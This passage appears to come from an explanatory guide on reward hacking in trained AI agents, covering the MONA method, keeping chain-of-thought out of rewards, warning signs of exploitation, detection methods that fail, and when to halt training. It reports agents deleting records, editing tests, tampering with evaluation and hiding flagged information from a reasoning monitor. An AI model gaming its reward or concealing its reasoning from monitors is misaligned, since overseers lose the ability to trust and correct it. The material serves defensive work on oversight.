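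MONA limits performance because an agent trained this way won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer doesn't understand, such as a move like AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, whose dangers are limited, and see it as preparation for much more capable ones. The language-model experiments had only two steps, while the city's analysis has 300, and an overseer would have to assess every one.

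MONA would stop the deletion at step 60 from earning credit for the firm conclusion at step 300. The deletion's reward would depend on whether the overseer approved of it in advance. If the overseer considered it routine, the agent would still learn to delete the records. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking and say MONA can't solve it. MONA also rules out using hindsight to score steps, which improved the scores in Liu and colleagues' household tasks, so a developer has to give up some accuracy to remove the incentive.

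### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal an exploit, for example if the agent writes that changing a test would be easier than fixing the code. OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from the graders that set the reward. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, training could remove the suspicious words but leave the behaviour, which would then be harder to detect. In the loan experiment, for example, the monitor penalised a word, and the model learned to pass on the same information without it.

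The practice makes judging harder, since the judges in the OSReward tests relied on the agent's own account. A compromise is to base the reward on actions and tool results, and have a separate monitor read the reasoning without affecting the reward. The Qwen Team's monitor fits the first part of this compromise, since it works from a log of commands, files and internet access.

### When to stop

As with rubrics, the clearest warning is that the reward rises but an independent measure of quality doesn't rise to match. The developer should regularly check new attempts using evidence the judge doesn't use, and compare the results with the judge's scores. This measure must stay out of the reward, or the agent will learn to exploit it too.

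Cheaper signals can show where to look:

- Attempts suddenly get much longer or shorter, as with the 17-token programs and the swollen web pages.
- One kind of action becomes more common, such as deleting records, editing tests or searching for existing solutions.
- The agent's confidence rises, but its rate of correct answers doesn't.
- The highest-scoring attempts start to resemble one another.

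Some plausible ways to detect exploitation don't work. Reddy M and Karmakar tracked the average size of the reward model's errors on newly labelled programs, but it had almost no relation to how much the model was overrating the agent's work (a rank correlation of 0.06). One possible reason is that this average treats underrated and overrated programs alike, so developers should track whether the errors favour the agent. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. It was almost perfect at recognising faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than guessing on the models that Wen and colleagues' own training had made misleading. Spot checks can also fail, because the developer may find the trained agent as convincing as the evaluators did.

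When developers stop training can matter as much as which reward they choose. The run with the frozen reward model peaked at a true score of about 0.6, higher than the final score of any other run, including the one that used real tests. Developers should therefore save versions of the agent throughout training and return to an earlier one if quality falls. They should stop immediately if they find even a single case of the agent tampering with its evaluation or leaving its permitted environment.

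Detecting a gradual decline takes enough data to distinguish it from chance. If an agent succeeds in about 60% of attempts, the standard error of the difference between two samples of 100 attempts is about 7 percentage points, so a drop to 50% could easily be chance. With 400 attempts in each sample, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and the same drop is clear evidence of a problem.

Nobody could read 400 of the city's 300-step analyses at every check. The city could instead keep past courses with known effects out of training and have a program compare the agent's conclusions with those effects. If the judge's scores rise while the agent gets more of these courses wrong, the city should pause the run, return to the best earlier version and read the newest high-scoring attempts to find out what the judge is missing.
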